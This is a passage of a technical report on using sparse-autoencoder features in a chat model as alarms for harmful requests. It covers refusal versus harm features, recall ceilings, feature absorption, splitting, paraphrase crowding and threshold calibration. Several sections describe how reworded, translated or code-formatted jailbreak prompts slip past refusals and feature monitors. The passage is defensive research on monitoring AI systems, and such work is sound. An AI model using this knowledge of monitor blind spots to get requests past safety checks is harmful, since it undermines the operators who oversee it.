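When the dictionary is large and the prompts are few, a feature can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by chance. If each of 65,536 features fired on a random half of all prompts, on average one of them would fire on all of eight harmful prompts and none of eight harmless ones, because the chance of that pattern is 1 in $2^{16}$, or 1 in 65,536. Real features mostly fire far less often, so the true risk is lower, but an operator should still test the chosen feature on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

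Even a large set of prompts may contrast the wrong thing. If the harmful prompts are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, the ranking will find chemistry features. Matching the topics fixes this but doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal*, for example, compares harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered. The two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a feature that detects either would score well.

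To find refusal features, Yeo and colleagues first shortlist the ten features at each layer whose decoder directions lie closest to the average difference between harmful and harmless activations. They then rank these by estimated effect on the first word of the reply, which is typically "I" in a refusal ("I cannot help"). Without the shortlist, ranking by this estimate often selected irrelevant features, because many things besides refusal affect the first word. The method gives better evidence that a feature takes part in refusing, but they did not design it to find the feature that misses the fewest harmful prompts.

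### Searching by label

An operator could also search for a word such as "refusal" in the automatic labels that a language model writes from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A convincing label is weak evidence for an alarm because the labelling model reads only texts on which the feature fired, not the harmful prompts that the feature missed. Suppose the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly all contain dangerous requests. The label "dangerous requests" would fit whether the feature fired on 90 of the service's 100 harmful prompts or on only five. A label therefore gives some evidence about precision at high activations but none about recall.

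Agreement between human and automatic raters doesn't remove the problem. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They ranked features by how much their activation differed between preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and kept the 32 that scored 5. They also gave GPT-4o and human annotators the same activating texts for 500 random features. The two ratings were identical for over 80% and never differed by more than two points. This is good evidence that GPT-4o reads the texts much as people do, but both saw only texts on which the features were active.

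The top-ranked feature in *SAFER*, number 1472, has a contrast score of 0.59. The score is positive, which means that the feature was more active in the preferred responses, and Shi and colleagues take positive scores as a sign of safe behaviour. But GPT-4o gives the feature nearly the opposite description, as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps the preferred responses mention the harmful content that they decline to provide. An operator who relied only on GPT-4o's description would have the wrong idea of when this feature fires.

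A search for "refusal" can also miss the right feature. In the Llama model that Yeo and colleagues studied, features related to "compliance" and "approval" were among those that most directly affected refusal. They sorted features by their effects rather than by their explanations, which they say "can be unfaithful". O'Brien and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which explanations described the contexts where features fire but failed to predict the effects of amplifying those features.

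### Harm, recognition and refusal

An alarm built on a "refusal" feature could detect that a request is harmful, that the model recognises it as harmful, or that the model declines it. Recognition here means only that the model's activations distinguish the request from harmless ones. An operator usually wants to detect harmful requests, but a feature found by any of the methods above may track whether the model declines.

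Suppose the chat service's model refuses 95 of the 100 harmful requests it receives each day and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 5,000. Perfect detectors for the three targets would behave as follows.

| Target | 95 harmful, refused | 5 harmful, answered | 5,000 harmless, refused | 994,900 harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | Alert | Alert | No alert | No alert |
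| The model recognises harm | Alert if recognised | Alert if recognised | Alert if mistaken for harm | Alert if mistaken for harm |
| The model declines | Alert | No alert | Alert | No alert |

The perfect refusal detector raises 95 alerts on harmful requests that the model declined, about 5,000 on harmless requests, and none on the five harmful requests that the model answered. Its recall is 95% when tested as a detector of harmful requests, but zero on the requests that led to a harmful answer. Its precision is about 1.9%, and it produces ten times as many alerts as the staff can read. The service could get nearly the same information by checking the replies for refusals.

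Refusal rates vary widely with the prompts. Without amplification, Phi-3 Mini refused 91% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 58% of those in WildGuard, many of which disguise the request as role-play or a hypothetical. It also refused 22% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Both sets are deliberately difficult, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary traffic. They show that a refusal detector is less useful when the model refuses poorly, and that it would be least useful against the disguised requests that most need an alarm.

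A refusal alarm can still help find accounts whose requests the model keeps refusing. Suppose the service's 1,000,000 daily prompts come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and five of them send all the harmful prompts. The model would refuse about 19 of the 20 requests from each harmful account. If wrongful refusals occur independently, an innocent account has about a 0.013% chance of three or more. A rule that flags accounts at three refusals would therefore flag about seven innocent accounts a day along with the five harmful ones. Staff who then read the flagged accounts' full histories would also find the five harmful requests the model answered.

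The real numbers would be less favourable. Wrongful refusals cluster among certain users. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a security professional who asks about malware may get several in a day. The rule also misses an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts or succeeds on the first attempt.

An alarm meant to catch harmful requests that the model answers needs the second target, and there is evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the raw activations of three chat models, without an SAE. They computed the average activation for harmful requests that a model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then took harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which average these were closer to.

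The result depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's text, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly similar to harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were similar to other harmless ones. Chat software then adds a few template tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. At the last of these, requests grouped instead by whether the model would refuse them.

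Zhao and colleagues then ran a causal test. They appended to each harmless prompt a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the correct answer was "No". Pushing the model's activations in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while pushing them in the refusal direction still produced "No". The model's assessment of the request could therefore change separately from its tendency to refuse.

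Yeo and colleagues found a similar division among SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They identified the features involved in refusing seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features, for concepts such as violence or drugs. Intervening on the harm features changed the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. This suggests that harm features come earlier in a chain that leads to refusal. A monitor on one refusal feature tracks only one of several, and a monitor on one harm feature may cover only one kind of harm.

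The most relevant comparison for an alarm is between harmful prompts reworded to look innocent and plain versions of the same requests, which the model refused. The figures show how much less the features activated on the reworded prompts.

| | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, model answered the reworded prompt | 73% lower | 49% lower |
| Llama, model answered the reworded prompt | 40% lower | 10% lower |
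| Gemma, model still refused | 18% lower | 30% lower |
| Llama, model still refused | 10% lower | 5% lower |

Refusal features lost much of their activation on the prompts that got through, where an alarm would be most valuable. Harm features held up better, especially in Llama. In Gemma they still lost about half their activation, mainly at the final template tokens. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is easier to detect at the end of the user's text. Max-pooling over the whole prompt and template mixes the two positions, so an operator who wants a harm alarm should test the user's text separately.

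Evidence is mixed on how much this separation helps detection. Zhao and colleagues built a harm detector from their harmfulness direction, and it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier, across several kinds of jailbreak. But in the study of 15 open models described earlier, monitors did no better than ordinary refusals on reworded prompts. Even if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, both can fail on many of the same prompts, because refusal normally depends on the model detecting that a request is harmful.

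### An audit of features that look right

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, measured how often a feature that appears to match a concept never fires for it. The main experiment used a toy network so that the correct answers were known. The network compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two 128-feature TopK SAEs on its activations, a good one with $k = 4$ and a deliberately poor one with $k = 13$.

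For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the feature whose decoder direction was most similar to the concept's direction, measured by absolute cosine similarity. This is 1 for directions that are the same or opposite and 0 for directions at right angles. Researchers commonly count a concept as found if the similarity is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each concept alone 500 times and recorded whether the matching feature fired.

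In the good SAE, all 22 concepts passed the 0.90 mark, but two of the matching features (9%) never fired. In the poor one, 17 of the 22 best matches (77%) never fired. The paper's abstract presents the 77% as a share of features that had passed the mark, but according to the paper itself, only one of the 17 had. A second run under stricter computing conditions gives a fairer comparison: 18 concepts passed in the poor SAE and three of their features (17%) never fired, while the good SAE again had two out of 22. Both of the features that never fired in the good SAE had a similarity above 0.999, well clear of the mark.

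This happened because the toy network saves space by storing some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along one line, and an SAE can rebuild both with a single feature. Suppose concept P moves the activation vector by +1 along the line and concept Q moves it by −1. Ignoring sign, the feature's direction has a similarity of 1 with both. But its encoder score is positive for P and negative for Q, and the cutoff sets negative scores to zero, so the feature fires for P but never for Q. An alarm for Q built on this feature would have a recall of zero.

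The same feature can still change Q. In the clearest case, when Bal forced it in the negative direction, the network's output for Q rose 310 times as much as its other outputs moved on average. Five features across the two SAEs were useless for reading a concept but effective for changing it. In principle, a feature could also fire reliably for a concept without being able to change it, but the audit reports no measured example. This matters for feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini and the two Qwen3 features, because the researchers chose them for their ability to change refusals, which doesn't establish that they fire when an alarm should sound.

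Bal arranges the possible checks in order of causal strength.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feature's direction and the concept's | The directions match | Whether the feature ever fires for the concept |
| Firing on examples of the concept | The feature fires when the concept is present | Whether it also fires on much else |
| Setting the feature to zero and measuring the output | The feature's own firing affects this concept more than others | Whether forcing the feature on changes the concept, and whether the result holds on new kinds of input |
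| Forcing the feature on and measuring the output | The feature can change the concept | Whether it fires for the concept by itself |

The evidence from a real language model is limited. Bal applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each, and lowered the pass mark to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, but for one of them the feature never fired. With so few passes, that result is compatible with a true rate of such failures from under 1% to about 58%. A single feature was also the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the nearest feature may have little to do with the concept an operator has in mind. The toy results come from one training run per SAE, and Bal warns against applying their exact figures to production models.

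Bal concludes that an SAE feature should only route cases to closer review, and that no automatic action should depend directly on whether the feature activates. The toy percentages only weakly support such a general rule, but there is little reason to skip the second check in the table, since it needs only one pass of the examples through the encoder. The two interventions matter less for an alarm, because a feature that reliably accompanies harmful requests is a useful detector even if the model doesn't use it.

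The operator can cover the gap left by the second check by measuring how often the feature fires on each of the four groups of requests from the chat-service example. A feature that tracks harm should fire on harmful requests whether or not the model answers them. One that tracks refusal will fire on refused requests, both harmful and harmless, and one that tracks a sensitive topic will also fire on harmless questions about that topic. Harmful requests that the model answered are the hardest to collect. The example service receives five a day, so a person would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen prompts to find one, and searching the refusals would find none. The operator would probably have to hire people to attack the model and keep the attempts that succeed.

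## Measuring how often the feature stays silent when it should fire

The SAE cutoff puts a ceiling on the alarm's recall. With $M$ for a prompt's highest activation and $\tau$ for an alert threshold above zero, every prompt that raises an alert has $M > 0$. Therefore

$$\text{recall}(\tau) = P(M \geq \tau \mid \text{harmful}) \;\leq\; P(M > 0 \mid \text{harmful}) = 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the share of harmful prompts on which the feature is zero at every token. The threshold does not appear on the right-hand side, so $1 - s$ is a ceiling on recall at every setting.

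The refusal feature fires on 85 of the invented service's 100 harmful prompts, so its recall can't exceed 85%. Actual recall is usually lower, because the feature fires too weakly on some prompts to trigger an alert. If one in ten of the 85 falls below the threshold, recall is 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%. The earlier budget calculations assumed a recall of 90%, which this feature can't reach.

AUROC can hide the ceiling on recall. Suppose the same feature fires on 0.5% of harmless prompts, but always more weakly than on the 85 harmful prompts it detects, so those 85 outrank every harmless prompt. The other 15 harmful prompts score zero and tie with the 99.5% of harmless prompts that also score zero. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it comes to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.995 × 0.5, or about 0.92. That looks respectable, but about 0.07 of it comes from the ties, and no threshold can catch the 15 tied harmful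 prompts without also flagging every harmless prompt.

### Why a long prompt helps less than it seems

Max-pooling gives the feature several chances, because one activation at any token is enough. If the feature fires at each of $n$ relevant tokens with probability $q$, independently, the chance that it fires at least once is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.3$, that is 83% for five relevant tokens and 97% for ten.

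But the tokens of one prompt are not independent, because they share a topic, a language and a style, and the model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. Suppose the feature never fires on the phrasings in 15% of harmful prompts, and fires at about 35% of relevant tokens in the rest, so the average is still 30%. Ten relevant tokens then give an 84% chance of firing instead of 97%, and a hundred give 85% instead of nearly 100%. More tokens can bring recall closer to 85% but not above it. The same firing rate per token fits both cases, so an operator has to measure recall per prompt.

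### Testing a feature on texts like its own examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, designed an automated test for missed firings. They ran two million tokens of ordinary text through a model and collected 15 passages on which the feature fired, mostly the strongest cases, each trimmed to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write ten new texts with the traits the passages shared. They then ran the new texts through the model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fired.

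The language model received no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such descriptions can be too general. A description would also make failures harder to interpret, since either the feature or the description could be flawed.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept only the 2,061 that fired at least 15 times in the two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own trimmed passages. These filters favour common features that need little context. A refusal feature might be rare and need more context, since dangerous requests are scarce in ordinary text and their danger may only become clear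 over several sentences.

The second filter also has a large effect. Across 112 smaller SAEs, the paper lists an average sensitivity of 0.83 without it and 0.98 with it. Part of that difference is a fair correction, because a feature may fail to fire on a trimmed passage only because the trimming removed text it depends on. The rest may come from discarding the features that are hardest to trigger.

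Most of the surviving features scored well. Among the 1,347 whose automatic labels also scored at least 0.9 for accuracy, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or lower. Eight fired on none of the new texts. The correlation between label quality and sensitivity was only 0.24.

To check whether the low scores came from poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini, human annotators compared 102 texts with the features' original examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, the annotators called 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. At least one annotator was also an author, but the blinding limits the bias this could introduce. A smaller weakness is that some generated texts had the words meant to activate the feature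 very near the start, leaving the model little context. These texts failed to activate their feature more often, which may explain three of the eight features that never fired.

A feature can score 100% on this measure and still miss most of the concept an operator cares about. Suppose an operator believes that a feature detects harmful requests, but it only detects requests about explosives. The feature's examples are all about explosives, as are the new texts, and it fires on every one, so its sensitivity is 100%. If 20 of the service's 100 harmful prompts concern explosives, its recall for harmful requests is 20%. The test finds misses only among the kinds of text the feature already responds to, so it can't show how much of the operator's concept the feature leaves out. It also counts any activation above zero, whereas an alert requires the activation to reach the threshold. A low score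 is therefore a good reason to reject a feature, but a feature with a high score still needs more testing.

### Absorption and splitting

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified one cause of these gaps. Some concepts imply others. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let $p$ be the direction in the model's activations for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. At the token "short", the activation vector contains $p + c$. An SAE with one feature for each direction can reconstruct this exactly, but both features have to be active.

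The SAE can also rebuild the vector with one feature. If the decoder direction of the "short" feature changes from $c$ to $p + c$, that feature rebuilds the vector just as accurately by itself, and the "starts with S" feature can stay at zero. Under a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, this lowers the total penalty by $\lambda$ whenever the word appears. Under the older L1 penalty, with decoder directions held at length 1, total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

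They reproduced it on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then made one concept, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

The same thing happens in SAEs for real language models. In one Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed feature 1085's contribution, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of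 "short". Removing only the part of that contribution that didn't point along "starts with S" had no significant effect. The model therefore still had the first-letter information, but an alarm that monitored only feature 6510 would have missed it.

A harm alarm could fail in the same way. If the dictionary has a general feature for harmful requests and a specific one for requests about nerve agents, training could make the general feature stay inactive on nerve agents. An alarm on the general feature would then miss a distinctive and perhaps notorious topic, because a topic gets its own feature only if it occurs often enough in the training data. This example is hypothetical, since Chanin and colleagues tested spelling, where the right answer is always known. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once.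 Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes a case only if the general feature is entirely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaces it.

Later SAEs reduce absorption considerably. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. A general feature among the first 2,048 has to fire on "short" even if a later feature is specific to that word, because the smallest dictionary must work without the later feature. With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that ranks activations across a batch of tokens. Its reconstructions were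 slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs also use Matryoshka training, so an operator can get this benefit without training a new SAE. Matryoshka training does not remove every gap, however. Tian and colleagues compared seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka ones, and found that average sensitivity fell in all of them as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope, it fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million.

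Splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several features that each cover a recognisable part, is easier to notice. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever another feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE needed three features per letter on average, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. A refusal alarm that used only one part of a split concept would have low recall even if it detected that part perfectly. Yeo and colleagues found several refusal features in both Gemma and Llama, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

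### Crowding at the SAE cutoff

A feature can also stop firing when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. Huang and colleagues studied this in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They had GPT-4o paraphrase texts, checked by hand that the meaning had survived, and measured how often features active on the original were also active on the paraphrase. To find out why some features were lost, they trained SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the number of features that TopK keeps.

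| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size changed sensitivity by only about two percentage points. The value of $k$ matters because scores are far apart near the top of the ranking but close together further down, so a larger $k$ puts the cutoff where a slight rewording can change the order. The last column gives the share of texts on which the last feature that TopK keeps scores less than 0.01 above the first one it rejects. In one case, the last feature kept, in 128th place, was only 0.022 above the cutoff and fell to 155th after a paraphrase. The SAE's reconstructions became more accurate as $k$ rose, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction accuracy would choose the setting with the least reliable rare features.

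How far a feature's score lies above the cutoff predicts well whether the feature will stay active after a paraphrase. Huang and colleagues grouped active features by this distance and measured how many dropped out after a paraphrase, both in the TopK SAE with $k = 128$ and in a Gemma Scope SAE, where each feature has its own JumpReLU cutoff. The table shows four of their groups for each SAE.

| Distance above the TopK cutoff | Dropped out | Distance above the JumpReLU cutoff | Dropped out |
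|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.16 | 94.1% | Under 0.20 | 61.8% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% | 0.55 to 1.41 | 28.6% |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 1.41 to 3.13 | 11.3% |
| Over 4.47 | 0.6% | Over 7.58 | 1.5% |

The two halves of the table use different distance scales, so their rows can't be compared directly, but both show the same steep decline. An operator can use this pattern to estimate how many detections are fragile before writing any paraphrases. If a feature fires on 85 of 100 harmful prompts but only just clears the cutoff on 30 of them, many of those 30 would probably be missed if users worded them differently.

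The exact figures may not apply to a live alarm. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, so each feature had only one chance to fire per text. Max-pooling gives it many, which should reduce the losses. But their "rare" features fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors, and they left rarer ones out of the averages for lack of data. In the largest SAE, these excluded features made up roughly 8,800 of about 11,900 working features. A feature that responds only to dangerous requests would probably be among them, so the study may provide little evidence about the features that matter most here.

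Crowding is also only part of the explanation. On a Qwen model, 74% of texts had a crowded cutoff, more than on GPT-2, but rare features still had a sensitivity of 0.93. Tian and colleagues found the opposite overall trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that keep more features active. They tested a different mix of features and used texts that shared a trait instead of paraphrases, which may account for the disagreement. An operator can't infer a refusal feature's reliability from $k$ alone.

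### A new training run gives different features

All of these measurements apply to one trained SAE, whose features depend partly on the random weights it started from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this dependence by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature to its closest counterpart in another run and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between two runs. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of features appeared in only one.

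Many of the unshared features had accurate explanations, so they were not all noise. One run might therefore produce a convincing refusal feature that a run with a different seed does not. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and larger dictionaries depended on it more than smaller ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. However, their dictionaries were smaller than those for Llama, and they compared only decoder directions. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to surface details, with the word "substring" appearing in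 39% of their automatic explanations, against 11% for stable features. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each run divides that region differently.

Variation between training seeds doesn't affect a running alarm's recall, because the deployed SAE stays fixed. But if the developer retrains the SAE, the old feature number no longer identifies the same feature, and even the closest match in the new dictionary may have a different recall. It also helps to check whether a candidate feature has a counterpart in a second SAE. If it doesn't, the refusal concept may be real but divided among features in a way specific to one training run.

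### What reduces the misses, and what it costs

The simplest fix is to monitor several features and raise an alert if any of them reaches its threshold. The alarm can then catch any harmful prompt on which at least one of the features fires. Suppose the invented service adds two harm features to its refusal feature. Of the 15 prompts that the refusal feature misses, one harm feature fires on six and the other on five, with two in common. Together they fire on nine of the missed prompts, which raises the ceiling from 85% to 94%.

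The false alerts add up too. If each feature has a false-positive rate of 0.03% and the features rarely fire wrongly on the same prompt, the combined rate is about 0.09%. That is about 900 false alerts a day, but the staff can read only 500 alerts, true or false. To stay within that limit, each feature would need a rate of about 0.014%, which requires higher thresholds that would miss some of the newly caught prompts. The right features may also be hard to find. When a concept splits, the resulting features resemble it, but an absorbing feature may not. The similarity between feature 1085 and "starts with S" was only 0.12. A general harm feature could have many such gaps, each caused by a different specific feature.

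The operator could instead apply the alert threshold to the encoder score, before the SAE cutoff removes it. This would have caught the paraphrase in the earlier toy example, and it suits features that fall just below the cutoff. In the JumpReLU test, the active features closest to the cutoff averaged 0.10 above it on the original text and 0.34 below it on the paraphrase, so a detector that uses scores could still register many of them. It also reduces the compute a TopK monitor needs, because the software needs only one feature's score. However, it may cause more false alerts, as described earlier, so the operator has to choose the threshold again.

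Encoder scores help much less with absorption. In the example above, the simplest encoder weights that make the "starts with S" feature fire on other words that start with S but not on "short" are $p - c$. For an ordinary word that starts with S, the score is 1. For "short", it is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a word that doesn't start with S, so no threshold on the score can separate the two.

Developers who can retrain the SAE can also use Matryoshka training to address absorption, with the drawbacks described above. To address crowding, Huang and colleagues designed an extra training penalty called pairwise rank stabilization. For each feature that is active on an original text, the penalty applies unless that feature scores higher on the paraphrase than the features ranked just below the cutoff. On 856 source texts not used to design the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features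 by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555. The SAE's reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888.

Even after the gain, rare features failed to fire on about 45% of paraphrases. The method also did little for other models, adding 1.7 points on Qwen and losing 0.8 on Gemma. The more important result for an alarm comes from the smaller set of texts, where Huang and colleagues also checked how often the features fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. That rate rose from 45% to 51%, while the rate on true paraphrases rose from 69% to 76%. Most of the improvement therefore came with features firing more readily in general. A separate audit in the paper found few false firings on unrelated text, but an operator who has to keep false positives near 0.04% would need to measure false firings directly.

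Lowering $k$ from 128 to 32 gave a bigger improvement in the same study, nearly 15 points, but made the reconstructions less accurate. A more direct attempt to force a gap at the cutoff failed, roughly quadrupling the reconstruction error and lowering the sensitivity of rare features to 0.43.

Gerasimov and colleagues addressed instability by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and using the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a normal one. The method requires training several SAEs first, and the researchers did not test whether the resulting features fire more reliably on reworded text. Any retraining also produces a new dictionary, so the operator has to find and check a refusal feature again.

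### A test protocol for a refusal feature

An operator can begin with Tian and colleagues' test, which needs no collection of harmful prompts. A feature that often fails on close imitations of its own examples isn't worth further work. Estimating the recall ceiling takes more effort because the test prompts can't be drawn from the feature's own firings. Suppose the invented service gathers 300 harmful requests from hired attackers and from staff who read random traffic. The set covers each kind of harm the alarm should catch and includes requests that the model answered.

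Staff then prepare several versions of every request. For paraphrases, they can reasonably follow Huang and colleagues' instruction to keep the meaning and approximate length but change the words and sentence structure. They would also translate each request into the languages the service's users write in, and put it into formats that occur in the service's traffic, such as a numbered list, a block of code or a message full of spelling mistakes. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested translations, so their results don't apply to that part. Someone who knows the language has to confirm that each version still asks for the same harmful thing, because otherwise the test would count a failed translation as a failure of the feature.

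Testers should apply the same changes to harmless requests. If the feature fires on any kind of code, a high firing rate on harmful requests written as code doesn't show that it detects harm. Fixed wrappers around a prompt raise further problems, which should be handled in retesting.

The operator runs every version through the same model, SAE software and chat template as the live service. For each one, the test records the highest activation, the highest encoder score before the cutoff, and whether the model refused. The results might look like this (all the figures are illustrative):

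| Version of the 300 harmful requests | Feature fires | Alarm raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85% | 77% |
| English paraphrase | 79% | 66% |
| Translation into Hindi | 58% | 41% |
| Block of code | 70% | 55% |

The middle column is the recall ceiling for each version. To get an overall ceiling for ordinary users, the operator should weight the rows by how common each kind of prompt is in its traffic. An attacker will look for the row with the lowest ceiling, so the operator should also count the requests on which the feature fires in all four versions. If there are 150, half of the requests have at least one version that the alarm cannot catch at any threshold.

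The recorded scores help explain the misses. A score just below the cutoff suggests crowding, and an alarm that reads the encoder score may catch the miss. If another feature fires on a whole group of misses, absorption or splitting is more likely, and adding that feature to the alarm may help. If a linear probe trained on the raw activations also fails on a version, the model may not represent the request as harmful at that layer, and another SAE feature from that layer is unlikely to help.

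Versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so an operator who tests 300 requests in four versions each should calculate uncertainty from a sample of 300, not 1,200. At a firing rate of 85%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Demonstrating a ceiling of at least 99% with 95% confidence would take about 300 requests with no misses. All versions of a request also have to be in the same dataset, either the one used to choose the feature or the one used to test it, as they were in Huang and colleagues' experiments. If the original is used to choose the feature and a paraphrase is used to test it, the measured recall will be too high.

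## Setting the alert threshold on harmless traffic

The alert threshold controls the false-positive rate, but it can't raise recall above the chosen feature's ceiling. An operator can measure the false-positive rate well because harmless prompts are plentiful. The hypothetical chat service receives 999,900 harmless prompts a day and can handle about 410 false alerts, so its target rate is 0.041%.

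To set the threshold, the service could draw 200,000 prompts at random from several weeks of its own traffic and split them in half (all figures here are illustrative). It runs the first half, the calibration set, through the same model, chat template and SAE software as the live alarm, and records the feature's highest activation in each prompt. The target allows 41 of these 100,000 prompts to raise an alert, so the threshold is the 41st highest of the recorded activations. The service then fixes the threshold and counts the false alerts in the second half, because the rate on the calibration set is 0.041% by construction and doesn't show how often new prompts will raise alerts. It also measures recall on harmful requests that weren't used to choose the feature.

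The harmless prompts should come from real traffic because the threshold depends on the few that activate the feature most. Cooking questions alone would make the threshold too low, and harmless questions written to sound dangerous would make it too high.

Random traffic also contains some harmful prompts, about ten in 100,000 at this service. With a recall of 77%, seven or eight of them would be among the 41 highest activations. If the service counted them as harmless, the threshold would be too high, and the true false-positive rate would be about 0.033%. The stricter target of 0.009% allows only nine prompts above the threshold, and the harmful ones would take up most of those places. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) analyses this problem for classifiers in general. It shows that wrong labels can make a standard method set a stricter threshold than necessary,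 and it gives a corrected version that chooses a lower threshold. A simpler remedy for the service is to have staff read the 100 highest-scoring prompts and remove the harmful ones. They needn't read the other 99,900, because those fall below the threshold whatever their labels.

### Quantiles, standard deviations and maxima

A quantile rule sorts the activations and sets the threshold so that a fixed share lie above it. ConceptGuard, a 2025 guardrail that uses SAE features to block prompts, offers a rare comparison with other rules. Its developers tried a fixed quantile, the mean activation plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the maximum activation seen. They tested these rules on 134 jailbreak-related features in a small Llama model and combined the features in several ways. The table gives the best setting for each combination, with two existing safeguards for comparison.

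| What blocks a prompt | Threshold for each feature | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one feature above its threshold | Mean + 3.5 standard deviations | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least eight features | Mean + 3 standard deviations | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| A vote based on individual tokens | Mean + 2.5 standard deviations | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| A total of at least ten firings | Mean + 3 standard deviations | 70.0% | 23.6% |
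| All 134 features | 95th percentile | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier | None | 39.2% | 0% |
| The model's own refusals | None | 21.6% | 1.6% |

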